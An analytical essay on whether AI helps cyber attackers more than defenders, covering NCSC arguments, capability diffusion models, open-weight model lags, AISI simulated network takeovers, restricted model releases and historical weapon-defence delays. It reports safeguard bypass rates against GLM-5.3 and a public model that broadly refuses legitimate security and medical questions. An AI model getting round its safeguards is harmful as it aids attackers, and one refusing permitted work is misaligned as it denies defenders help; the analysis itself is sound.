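In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI will help attackers more than defenders for now. Chismon's NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, opens with a maxim that Chismon credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive ..." Attackers ask whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection. Defenders have to get money to replace an old server, find a time when the business can do without a system, or win approval for a firewall change that might break something. Heaton (2026) relays these examples from the NCSC in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*.

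Chismon's argument also has a technical part, which Alexander Martin (2026) sets out in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An AI agent does best when its success is easy to check. An attacker's agent gets clear feedback when an exploit runs or a planted program makes contact. A defender's agent often gets none, because a quiet network may be secure or may just not have been attacked yet.

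Defenders also risk more from mistakes than attackers do. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defender works on live systems, and a bad patch can cut off every employee who works from home. Somebody has to approve the change and answer for it. Chismon remarks that a board may see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that causes the same outage, except that it can reprimand the defender.

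Defenders therefore still need a budget and approval, however fast the technical work becomes. Like the fixed wait in patching, the wait for these takes up a larger share of the defender's time as everything else speeds up. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) makes the same point about AI attack tools, which need no approval from a change board and no security budget for the next financial year.

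Flake's maxim is too sweeping. Some defensive work has a clear measure of success. In DARPA's contest, a system could run an exploit against its own patch to see whether the exploit still worked. Checking that the patch broke nothing else is harder, but that is partly a technical problem too. Money may also matter less than the maxim implies. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), security chiefs ranked budget near the bottom of their obstacles, below knowledge and skills, some of which AI can supply. But Darktrace sells AI security products, and its survey of more than 1,500 security professionals doesn't cover firms that employ none.

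Chismon suggests that defenders start by using AI for low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for a human analyst. To judge riskier jobs, an organisation can ask how many systems an action would reach, how much it would affect them, how critical they are, how predictable the result is and whether anyone could undo it. The NCSC is itself building Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon says the problem of making such agents safe enough to act alone is still unsolved, so organisations should meanwhile keep improving their security by ordinary means.

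A company's directors can quickly remove some of the political obstacles, for example by approving a regular time for patching. The law firm Slaughter and May quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that all business leaders, not just technical staff, must take responsibility for security. In November 2026 the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" in *Cyber chief* for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers old weaknesses.

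### Organisations at the trailing edge

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about "trailing-edge organisations", the ones that have put off security work the longest. They run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Google may be able to match whatever attackers spend, so it matters to Google whether AI makes attack or defence cheaper. The paper argues that for a firm that barely invests in defence, the important question is how many more attacks will reach it.

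Until now such firms have relied on being unprofitable to attack. Suppose an attack takes 500 worth of an expert's time and has a 5 per cent chance of yielding 5,000. The expected return is 250, which is less than the attack costs. If AI cuts the cost to 100, the attack becomes profitable, even though nothing about the firm has changed. Basic protections that reduced the chance of success to 1 per cent would cut the expected return to 50 and make the attack unprofitable again.

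The prediction assumes that AI will keep improving and that criminals will have models that help them, either because the models have no safeguards or because the criminals can get round them. It also assumes that attacks have so far been limited more by a shortage of skilled attackers than by a shortage of weak targets, and that trailing-edge firms will be slow to use AI for defence. The PaperCut campaign fits all of this quite well, since one attacker's agents broke into hundreds of organisations, about half of them schools or other educational bodies.

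Evidence of a wider rise in attacks took longer to appear. In late September 2026, Alexander Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The NCSC also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which is roughly what one would expect if attackers were reaching firms that had neglected the basics.

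More attacks should also make protection a better investment. In the earlier example, the fix saves the firm 60. If attacks become two-thirds more frequent, it saves 100 and pays for itself without any new law. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that firms will make this investment too late. Security staff are already scarce, and after a wave of attacks everyone would try to hire them at once. Replacing old systems can then take years, and outsiders keep bearing their share of the losses in the meantime.

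It recommends fairly cheap measures for organisations. They should give one senior person the authority to order security changes, measure how long patches take to reach every machine, and keep a complete list of their systems, all of which Equifax had failed to do. They should also check a supplier's security record before signing a contract and use AI tools to review any code they write themselves.

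The paper's main proposal for governments is to let people sue a firm that loses their data after failing to take reasonable precautions. The law would also set a minimum standard. The firm would then have to count some of the outsiders' loss of 200 in its own calculation. This would probably work best on large companies, which have lawyers to warn them, so the paper also recommends subsidised security audits for small ones and public investment in defensive tools that need little effort from each firm.

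### Attackers have organisations too

Attackers also have budgets, staff shortages and bosses. The criminal group Conti, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, advertised jobs that required considerable training. People with such skills can often earn a good living legally, at least in countries with a software industry. Those who choose crime risk arrest, even abroad. In 2025 Italian police, acting on a request from the United States, detained a Chinese traveller accused of hacking.

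Contrary to Flake's maxim, some attackers also have political problems. Governments that tolerate hackers may turn on them if an attack causes a diplomatic crisis. After a 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of petrol in the American South, the group allegedly responsible said it had not meant to cause such disruption. The PaperCut attacker's instructions to avoid certain countries, mainly former Soviet ones, may show the same caution about the authorities at home.

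*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* accepts that these limits have protected weak firms, but expects AI to loosen them. A group that uses agents needs fewer skilled employees. Investigators often identify attackers by the tools they reuse and the hours they work, but an agent can write new tools and work all night. With more attackers, restraint by a few established groups would protect fewer victims. The argument about staff is stronger, because PaperCut has already shown how much one attacker can do. The effect on arrests is less certain, because attackers who rent a model from a company leave records there, though they can avoid this by running an open-weight model privately.

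### How Ciaran Martin would keep the balance

Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC and ran it until 2020, thinks the balance can hold if governments give firms better incentives. Martin (2025), in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, starts by observing that cyberspace has seen a great deal of harm but none of the predicted catastrophes. The Computer Weekly interview *Ciaran Martin* (2025) gives three reasons. Systems that could kill people, such as air traffic control, tend to have fail-safes. The most dangerous capabilities have belonged to states with some fear of escalation. And code that can do harm can usually also do good that offsets it.

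Martin thinks AI calls the last two into question, because it makes it easier to do something disruptive. But he doubts that it provides "magic new tools", and expects defenders to gain more than attackers from scanning for vulnerabilities, since they can patch what they find. That depends on firms installing the patches. Martin believes companies mostly behave rationally and obey the law, and that British law has been very demanding about personal data but has required little of them on keeping services running. He cites the serious 2025 attack on Marks and Spencer, a well-run retailer, as a reason to look at what firms have been told to prioritise.

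An attack that stops a factory or a hospital may expose no personal data, in which case the proposed right to sue over lost data would give its victims nothing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* acknowledges this gap but expects firms that protect their data to become more secure in general. Martin's approach would reward resilience directly, including the ability to keep working during an attack and recover quickly afterwards. He argues that a market economy will produce plenty of security if firms have a reason to buy it.

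Martin also wants skills at several levels, from a few elite defence units to ordinary employees who know the basics. He warns that keeping the balance will take many years of sustained policy. His most immediate worry is that powerful attack tools are becoming available to people who never had them.

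## How fast a dangerous capability spreads, and what restricting access buys

A powerful tool reaches new people when someone finds a cheaper way to make it, or when someone who already has it shares it or loses it. EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry, spread because the US National Security Agency lost control of it. AI models can spread either way, and how fast they spread determines how long defenders have to prepare.

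### Falling costs and the leaders' head start

Training a program to sort photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown attribute such falls to two trends in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The number of calculations that AI chips could do per dollar doubled about every two years, and every nine months better training methods halved the number of calculations needed for image recognition. Together these trends would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

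In their model, a developer who invests i dollars in training gets a performance of

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h(i) is the number of calculations the money buys, and f_a turns calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time, so any given level of performance becomes cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and any given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

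Suppose a leading company spends $100 million on a model that can break into corporate networks, and the cost of training an equally good model falls 3.6-fold a year. A firm with $8 million could match it after about two years, and a group with $1 million after a little over three and a half. But a year after its first model, the leader could spend another $100 million and get what would have cost $360 million at the start, so it would already have a better model by the time the smaller groups matched its first.

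This gives the leader what Pilz and colleagues call a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who would misuse it. During that time the leader can warn governments and use its model to find weaknesses before less capable models can. The leader may increase its advantage by spending more and keeping its methods secret. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4 in 2023. It also published far less about how GPT-4 worked than about earlier models.

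### When a lead doesn't help

A lead in AI gives little advantage once a better model is no longer more useful for the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times a student's budget can't read them noticeably better. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. A rich defender can still run more copies of a model at the ceiling, which helps with tasks like searching a lot of code, but each copy is no more capable than the attacker's.

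Attack may also be so much easier than defence that defenders can't keep up even with a better model, as with a toxic agent that has no easy cure. Defenders would then learn of the danger during the critical period but have no remedy for it. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities before anyone knows whether the restrictions will be necessary.

The biggest spenders aren't always the first to develop a capability. Training AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3. A government that monitored only the largest training runs would miss a dangerous model of that size.

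Even a leader with a useful advantage has to notice the danger and act on it. Developers sometimes learn what a model can do only after the public has started using it. They may also have little reason to build defences for other people, so governments might have to pay for those defences. Some defences, such as reading private messages to find AI-written manipulation, also need people's permission, which they may reasonably refuse.

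### Clancy's formula

The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how fast the field is moving. Clancy (2024) combines the two in a formula in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a paper mainly about whether faster science is still a good thing if it also helps terrorists engineer viruses.

The argument starts from the high price of new technology, which means large organisations get it first. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about one in a thousand American workers, and only states have ever built nuclear weapons. Most people don't want to harm others, so groups that do tend to be small, and they can't recruit openly.

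Let A be the number of technological capabilities that large organisations have. It grows at a rate g each year. Small groups get each capability T years later, so they have a = A ÷ (1 + g)^T. A share s of all capabilities is protective and a share o is offensive. If large organisations only defend and small groups only attack, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is

sA ÷ (oa) = (s ÷ o) × (1 + g)^T

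Now suppose AI gives small groups a share x of the capabilities they would otherwise still be waiting for. They then have a + x(A − a), and the ratio becomes

(s ÷ o) ÷ ((1 − x) ÷ (1 + g)^T + x)

For example, if s = o, capabilities grow by 5 per cent a year and the lag is 20 years, large organisations have about 265 capabilities of each type for every 100 that small groups have, since 1.05^20 is about 2.65. Without AI (x = 0), the ratio is 2.65. If AI closes half the gap (x = 0.5), small groups gain half of the missing 165 and have about 182, so the ratio falls to 1.45. Closing half the gap therefore removes nearly three-quarters of the defenders' advantage over an even ratio of 1.

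Clancy concludes that faster science favours defence, because more discoveries then fall within the T years when only large organisations have them. This holds even if most discoveries are offensive, though defence may then start far behind. But when s = o, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ x however fast science moves, so the limit is 2 at x = 0.5.

The formula counts every capability equally, though one engineered virus could matter more than a hundred protective inventions. It also assumes that large organisations never attack, but one state was behind the Equifax breach and another wrote EternalBlue. It assumes that defenders use whatever they have as soon as they have it, but some English health trusts didn't install Microsoft's free patch. Finally, the danger can grow even when the ratio is steady, because the number of ways to attack still grows, by 5 per cent a year in the example.

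### How far behind open-weight models are

For hacking by AI, researchers can estimate the lag directly by comparing the release dates of the best open-weight models and the older closed models they match. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did as well as closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tests of particular hacking skills. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tests. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

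Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the months back from October, so part of the lag may be the time since GLM-5.3 came out. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reports that the model was well behind the leading American ones, in line with AISI's earlier estimate.

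These lags are much shorter than the years in the $100 million example because small groups don't have to wait until they can afford to train a model; another large company trains one and gives it away. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, which is far too many for a laptop, but anyone can rent suitable computers by the hour.

When progress is this fast, a lag of a few months can mean a big gap in ability. AISI measured the length of hacking tasks by the time they would take a person. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, leading models could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those manageable by models four to seven months behind. Two closed models released in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend.

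If AI capability doubles every 4.7 months, a six-month lag gives a ratio of about 2.4 in Clancy's formula, almost as high as a 20-year lag at 5 per cent growth. The comparison is loose because the doubling time is for task length, which isn't a count of capabilities. Still, it suggests that a short lead can be valuable in a fast-moving field. But hospitals and software maintainers have to use that lead, and they haven't sped up nearly as much.

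### Simulated attacks and what they cost

AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in April. AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now beaten it. The cost and number of attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

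| Network | Model | Result | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.19 |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | $46 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average | $85 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 steps on average; finished in 3 of 10 attempts | – |
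| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts | About $50 for the quickest |

The costs given for The Last Ones are for a full-length run at advertised prices, whether or not the attack succeeds, so $1.19 is the cost of an attempt, not of a successful break-in. The $50 run achieved a complete takeover in 5 hours and 18 minutes. At that price, an attacker could try a hundred companies for $5,000.

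Real companies should be harder to attack than these networks. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is watching, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Lohn pointed out that layers of defence give a defender time to detect an intruder, but this helps only if someone is watching. Zero Energy had no security team either, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9). AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions would not necessarily carry out the same attacks for a criminal.

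In April the best model completed an attack on a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. By December another had succeeded in every attempt against a much better defended network. The NCSC responded with a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. If the lag of four to seven months holds, by the middle of 2027 people will be able to download a model that can beat Zero Energy. But AISI warns that its measurements don't show whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps on the same schedule. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has already completed a simulated network attack. Moonshot has since released the model's parameters.

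### Restricted release in 2026

To hold back a capability, a developer can limit who uses the model, restrict which requests it answers or delay its release. Anthropic did all three in 2026.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits on its own.

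Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable, blocks a broad range of questions about biology and cyber security. This makes the block hard for attackers to evade, but it is bound to stop some students, doctors and network administrators too. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. A pause by one company gives defenders extra time only if other companies with similar models also wait or have good safeguards.

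Users can get round the safeguards on many models. Fasano and colleagues did so with GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their comparison deserves some caution. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* lists six factors that affect whether an AI model mainly helps attackers or defenders:

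- what the model can do
- who has access to it
- how easily people can modify it
- how its developer releases it
- what safeguards and monitoring it has
- the political and legal setting

Publishing a model's parameters largely ends the developer's control over access, modification, release and safeguards, because the developer can no longer monitor for misuse or withdraw the model. A company that keeps the model on its own computers can tighten or loosen these controls later. This is a reason to start with a restricted release when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is.

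### The case for restriction, and what it costs

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for restricting access by analogy with weapons of mass destruction. Governments have long controlled enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons, and the paper credits those controls with helping to keep catastrophes rare. It proposes treating advanced AI chips similarly, because they are physical objects that officials can count and inspect. It also recommends that companies protect model parameters from theft, and that governments agree never to release the parameters of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. These measures are meant to stop terrorists and small hostile states. The paper argues that keeping secrets from a superpower would take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

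Restriction also keeps tools from defenders. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* accepts that limited access slows the spread of protective uses, and people with little access to AI may be the least able to protect themselves against it. How much this hurts defenders varies. Open-source maintainers already get more reports of flaws than they can fix, so letting more people search their code would not help them much at first. A company with private code loses more when it is denied access, because outsiders can't search the code for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes letting people with a legitimate need, such as virologists who study dangerous viruses, use restricted capabilities after an identity check, and cutting off anyone who abuses them. This seems workable for a university or a bank, but a small firm with no security staff may never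 apply.

Defenders could also end up with weaker tools than attackers. A hospital's security team that asks Claude Fable how an exploit works may get a refusal, while a criminal can run GLM-5.3 without needing permission. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used $1,000 of computing to build a working attack on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The hospital can download GLM-5.3 too, and Fasano and colleagues agree that it can help defenders. But once attackers have a model that good, refusing defenders the same help protects nobody. Restrictions make most sense for capabilities that aren't yet available elsewhere.

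Another objection is that restricting access concentrates power. With Project Glasswing, a private company decided which organisations deserved a head start. Such a company may choose sensibly, but it isn't accountable to the organisations it leaves out. Pilz and colleagues note that where people compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can bring large rewards. Open-weight models offer some protection against this concentration of power. AISI notes that people can run them without sending data to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw them.

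*Superintelligence Strategy* mentions the related claim that export controls on chips concentrate power, but only as part of a wider case for having no restrictions, a position it calls "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy". It rejects that position on national security grounds and leaves the worry about power largely unanswered. The paper does oppose a single government-led project to monopolise advanced AI, but mainly because rival states would try to sabotage it. Independent oversight of who gets access would reduce this concentration of power, but a government that ran the oversight would itself gain power.

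The most practical objection is that restrictions don't work for long. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that attempts to keep military science secret worked only briefly, "lasting perhaps half a decade". For hacking models, the lead in 2026 is closer to half a year. Clancy, who quotes von Neumann, replies that even a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. *Superintelligence Strategy* also says that restriction is temporary but gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

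Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, reconsidered their risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a series of serious vulnerabilities came to light in October. He took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the surge in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If it does, defenders will still be busy when the next restricted capability becomes public.

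The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly defenders can act. Most organisations could install an existing patch within four to seven months, judging by the times Moody's measured. Replacing an old control system at a waterworks can take years, and the system's maker may have gone out of business. Nearly seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, open-source projects had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

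## Weapons and their answers, from siege cannon to drones

Italian cities took decades to replace their medieval walls after cannon became good enough to knock them down. People have been developing defences against new weapons for far longer than they have been patching software, and the delays have ranged from days to most of a century.

### Siege cannon and angled fortresses

The first European guns did little damage to stone castles, but by about 1450 guns could bring down a wall. Siege guns helped the French retake Normandy from the English in roughly a year, in 1449–50, and Ottoman guns broke the walls of Constantinople in 1453. When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494 with lighter bronze guns on wheeled carriages, the castle of Monte San Giovanni, which had reputedly once held out for years, fell within hours.

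Cannon could break through the high, thin walls that had worked well against ladders. The people of Pisa found a partial solution in 1500, when they dug a ditch and built an earth rampart behind a section of wall that French and Florentine guns were battering. The attackers broke through the wall but couldn't get past the rampart. Over the next few decades, Italian engineers developed this into a new kind of fortress with low, thick walls and packed earth to absorb the shot. Arrowhead-shaped bastions stuck out at the corners so that defenders on each one could fire along the face of the next, leaving attackers nowhere to shelter.

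Whole cities had such defences from the 1530s, about 80 years after the guns became effective. Sieges that had taken days could then take months. But the new walls were extremely expensive. Rome dropped a plan for 18 bastions after seeing the cost of one. Siena spent so much on fortifications in the 1550s that it could not pay for a relief army, and it lost its independence in 1555 with many of them unfinished.

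### The machine gun

Hiram Maxim built the first fully automatic machine gun in 1884. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, modern rifles and artillery killed about 10,000 Mahdist soldiers and lost about 50 of its own. This army was invading the country, but for much of the battle it stood still and shot at people running towards it. Early machine guns were heavy and used a lot of ammunition, so they suited troops who could stay in one place.

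In 1914 the machine gun favoured soldiers in trenches, which counts against the idea that new weapons favour attackers. Many European commanders believed at the time that attackers had the advantage. Prussia had won quick, easy victories in 1866 and 1870, and generals expected the next war to go the same way. French infantry advanced across open fields in August 1914, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on the 22nd alone. Nearly 20,000 British soldiers died on the first day of the Somme in 1916. Artillery killed more people in that war than machine guns did, but together they made a mass advance in the open close to suicidal.

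Here the attackers needed an answer. Britain first used tanks in September 1916, and by 1918 the better armies also had new infantry tactics, in which small groups moved from cover to cover while artillery kept the defenders' heads down. The delay was two to four years counting from 1914, or more than thirty counting from the invention of Maxim's gun.

### Chlorine and the gas mask

Governments agreed on a safeguard against poison gas before it was used in battle. At The Hague in 1899, they pledged not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine, and the wind carried the gas into the Allied trenches. Because the troops had fired no projectiles, Germany could argue that it had kept to the letter of the agreement.

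The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. German commanders had treated the attack as a trial and had few reserves ready, so they gained much less than they could have. Within days, Allied soldiers were holding wet cloths over their mouths, which helped because chlorine dissolves in water. British troops had chemically treated hoods by the summer, and in 1916 they began to receive the box respirator, which filtered air through charcoal and other chemicals.

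Attackers changed the gas as the masks improved. They introduced phosgene in December 1915 and mustard gas in July 1917. Mustard gas burns the skin, so a mask alone was not enough protection. Gas injured about a million soldiers over the war but caused only around 1 per cent of military deaths.

The gas mask arrived about as quickly as a defence can. Chemists already knew how to neutralise chlorine, armies paid for the masks, and each mask protected the person who had to put up with the discomfort of wearing it. Gun safes and software patches rarely have all three advantages.

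### U-boats and convoys

Germany began its first submarine campaign against merchant shipping in February 1915. Convoys, groups of merchant ships with an armed escort, were already a centuries-old defence, and Britain had used them during the Napoleonic Wars. Yet the Admiralty didn't try an ocean convoy against U-boats until May 1917, after German submarines and other weapons had sunk more than 800,000 tons of shipping in one month.

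Naval officers delayed using convoys because they thought that grouped ships would be one big target, that merchant captains couldn't keep formation and that there weren't enough escorts. The last worry came partly from misleading official figures, which showed about 2,500 ships entering British ports each week and as many leaving. Those figures included every small coastal vessel. Only about 140 of the weekly arrivals were ocean-going ships that needed protection.

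The worry that a convoy would make one big target was also wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 ships sail separately, each with a 10 per cent chance of meeting a U-boat that sinks it. On average, three are lost. A convoy of all 30 is only slightly easier to find than a single ship, because it is still tiny compared with an ocean. Suppose a U-boat has a 12 per cent chance of finding it, and sinks two ships before the escort drives it off. The average loss is then 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 ships. Actual ocean convoys in 1917 and 1918 lost fewer than one ship in a hundred.

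The United States had to relearn this in the Second World War. For months after it entered the war, ships along its east coast sailed alone, and U-boats sank them in large numbers until coastal convoys began in May 1942. Most of the delay came after the solution existed, as with nuclear locks and free patches.

### Ballistic missiles and missile defence

Germany fired its first V-2 missiles at Paris and London on 8 September 1944. They fell faster than sound, and nobody shot one down. The attacks killed more than 2,500 people in Britain and many more in Belgium, and stopped when Allied armies overran the launching areas the following spring.

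A Soviet test interceptor destroyed a missile warhead in 1961, but hitting one warhead whose path you know is much easier than protecting a country. The United States declared a missile defence site in North Dakota operational in October 1975 and shut it down within months, partly because the Soviet Union could easily overwhelm it.

President Ronald Reagan set a much larger goal in March 1983. The Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the ideas for it included lasers and interceptors in orbit. The American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that researchers would need at least another decade to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. The government had spent about $30 billion by 1993, when it ended the programme in that form without having deployed the shield.

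In 1985, Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, had set two sensible conditions for a missile shield. It should survive an attack on itself, and adding to it should cost less than the extra missiles needed to beat it. The second condition applies the cost ratio to each side's additional spending. The missile's owner can easily respond with cheap decoys, which drift alongside the real warhead above the atmosphere and can look much like it.

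Defence has done better against shorter-range missiles. The American Patriot system made the first claimed interceptions in combat in 1991, though analysts still argue over how many were real. In April 2024 Israel and its allies stopped most of the more than 100 ballistic missiles that Iran fired in one night. Ukraine has done much worse in 2026. From September to November it intercepted 26 Russian ballistic and hypersonic missiles, about 8 per cent of those fired, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

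### Cheap drones and cheaper interceptors

In autumn 2022, Russia began attacking Ukraine with Iranian-designed Shahed drones, small propeller aircraft that fly to a fixed target and explode. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI may spread weapons technology, reports that the drones took out a third of Ukraine's electrical grid in a week, though only 20 per cent of them survived Ukraine's defences. Russia was also firing cruise missiles at the grid, so the drones did not cause all the damage, but a defence that stops four in five drones can clearly still leave a country with heavy losses.

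The early problem for defenders was price. Published estimates for a propeller-driven Shahed in 2025 ranged from about $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot missile costs about $4 million. Machine guns on trucks were cheap but had a short range, and jamming didn't always work. Ukrainian companies then developed small interceptor drones, which sold for roughly $1,000 to $5,000 in 2025 and early 2026.

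If it takes two $2,500 interceptors to bring down one $35,000 Shahed, the attacker spends $35,000 and the defender $5,000, a ratio of 7:1 in favour of defence. With one Patriot missile per drone, the ratio would be about 1:114. The 7:1 figure leaves out radar, crews and the damage from drones that get through, and interceptors have to be near every place worth attacking. Still, the change is enormous, and it came from a cheaper countermeasure rather than a more expensive Shahed.

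Interceptors were proven in 2025 but were not used effectively at scale until spring 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine flew nearly 55 per cent more interceptor missions in March than in February. By May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the overall rate declined during 2025, then rose from 80.2 per cent in December to 90 per cent in March. That rise roughly halved the share that got through.

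Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds, which are too fast for many of the interceptors built to catch propeller drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate this.

| Period in 2026 | What Russia launched | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| March | All types counted | 90% |
| October | Propeller-driven Shaheds | 89% |
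| October | Jet-powered Shaheds | 66% |
| One week in late November | Drones other than jets | 91% |
| One week in late November | Jet-powered Shaheds | 77% |
| September to November | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | About 8% |

The October figures come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), and the late November figures come from Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. Both sets are a combatant's own numbers, and their categories don't match exactly, since "neutralised" can include drones lost to jamming.

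Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473 Shaheds launched in October, or 75 per cent. Given that it destroyed 66 per cent of the jets and 89 per cent of the propeller drones, about six in ten of the Shaheds must have been jets. That is around 3,900, up from 350 in June. So Ukraine was getting better at stopping propeller drones while Russia was replacing them with jets, which are harder to stop.

The defence was catching up by November. Vivdych cites a count of 255 jets not shot down in one week that month, which at a 77 per cent interception rate implies about 1,100 launched. The October figures imply about 890 launched a week, of which about 300 got through. Russia was launching more jets but getting slightly fewer past the defences. Interceptor crews depend on American satellite services, however. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports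 that recent restrictions on those services exposed this weakness just as some units were reaching interception rates of about 80 per cent against jets.

### How long the answers took

| Weapon | First effective use | Answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siege cannon | About 1450 | Earth ramparts by 1500, angled fortresses around whole cities from the 1530s | 50 to 80 years |
| Machine gun | 1914, between European armies | Tanks in 1916, new infantry tactics by 1918 | 2 to 4 years |
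| Chlorine gas | April 1915 | Wet cloth, then the box respirator in 1916 | Days, then about a year |
| U-boats against merchant ships | February 1915 | Ocean convoys from May 1917 | 2 years and 3 months |
| Ballistic missiles | September 1944 | First claimed combat interceptions in 1991 | 46 years, and still partial |
| Propeller-driven Shaheds | Autumn 2022 | Interceptor drones at scale in spring 2026 | About 3½ years |
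| Jet-powered Shaheds | June 2026 | 77 per cent shot down in a week in late November | 5 months, and still partial |

The weapon came first in every row, which supports the general claim as far as timing goes. This is partly due to how the cases are chosen, because people only talk about an "answer" when something went wrong first. The starting dates are also debatable.

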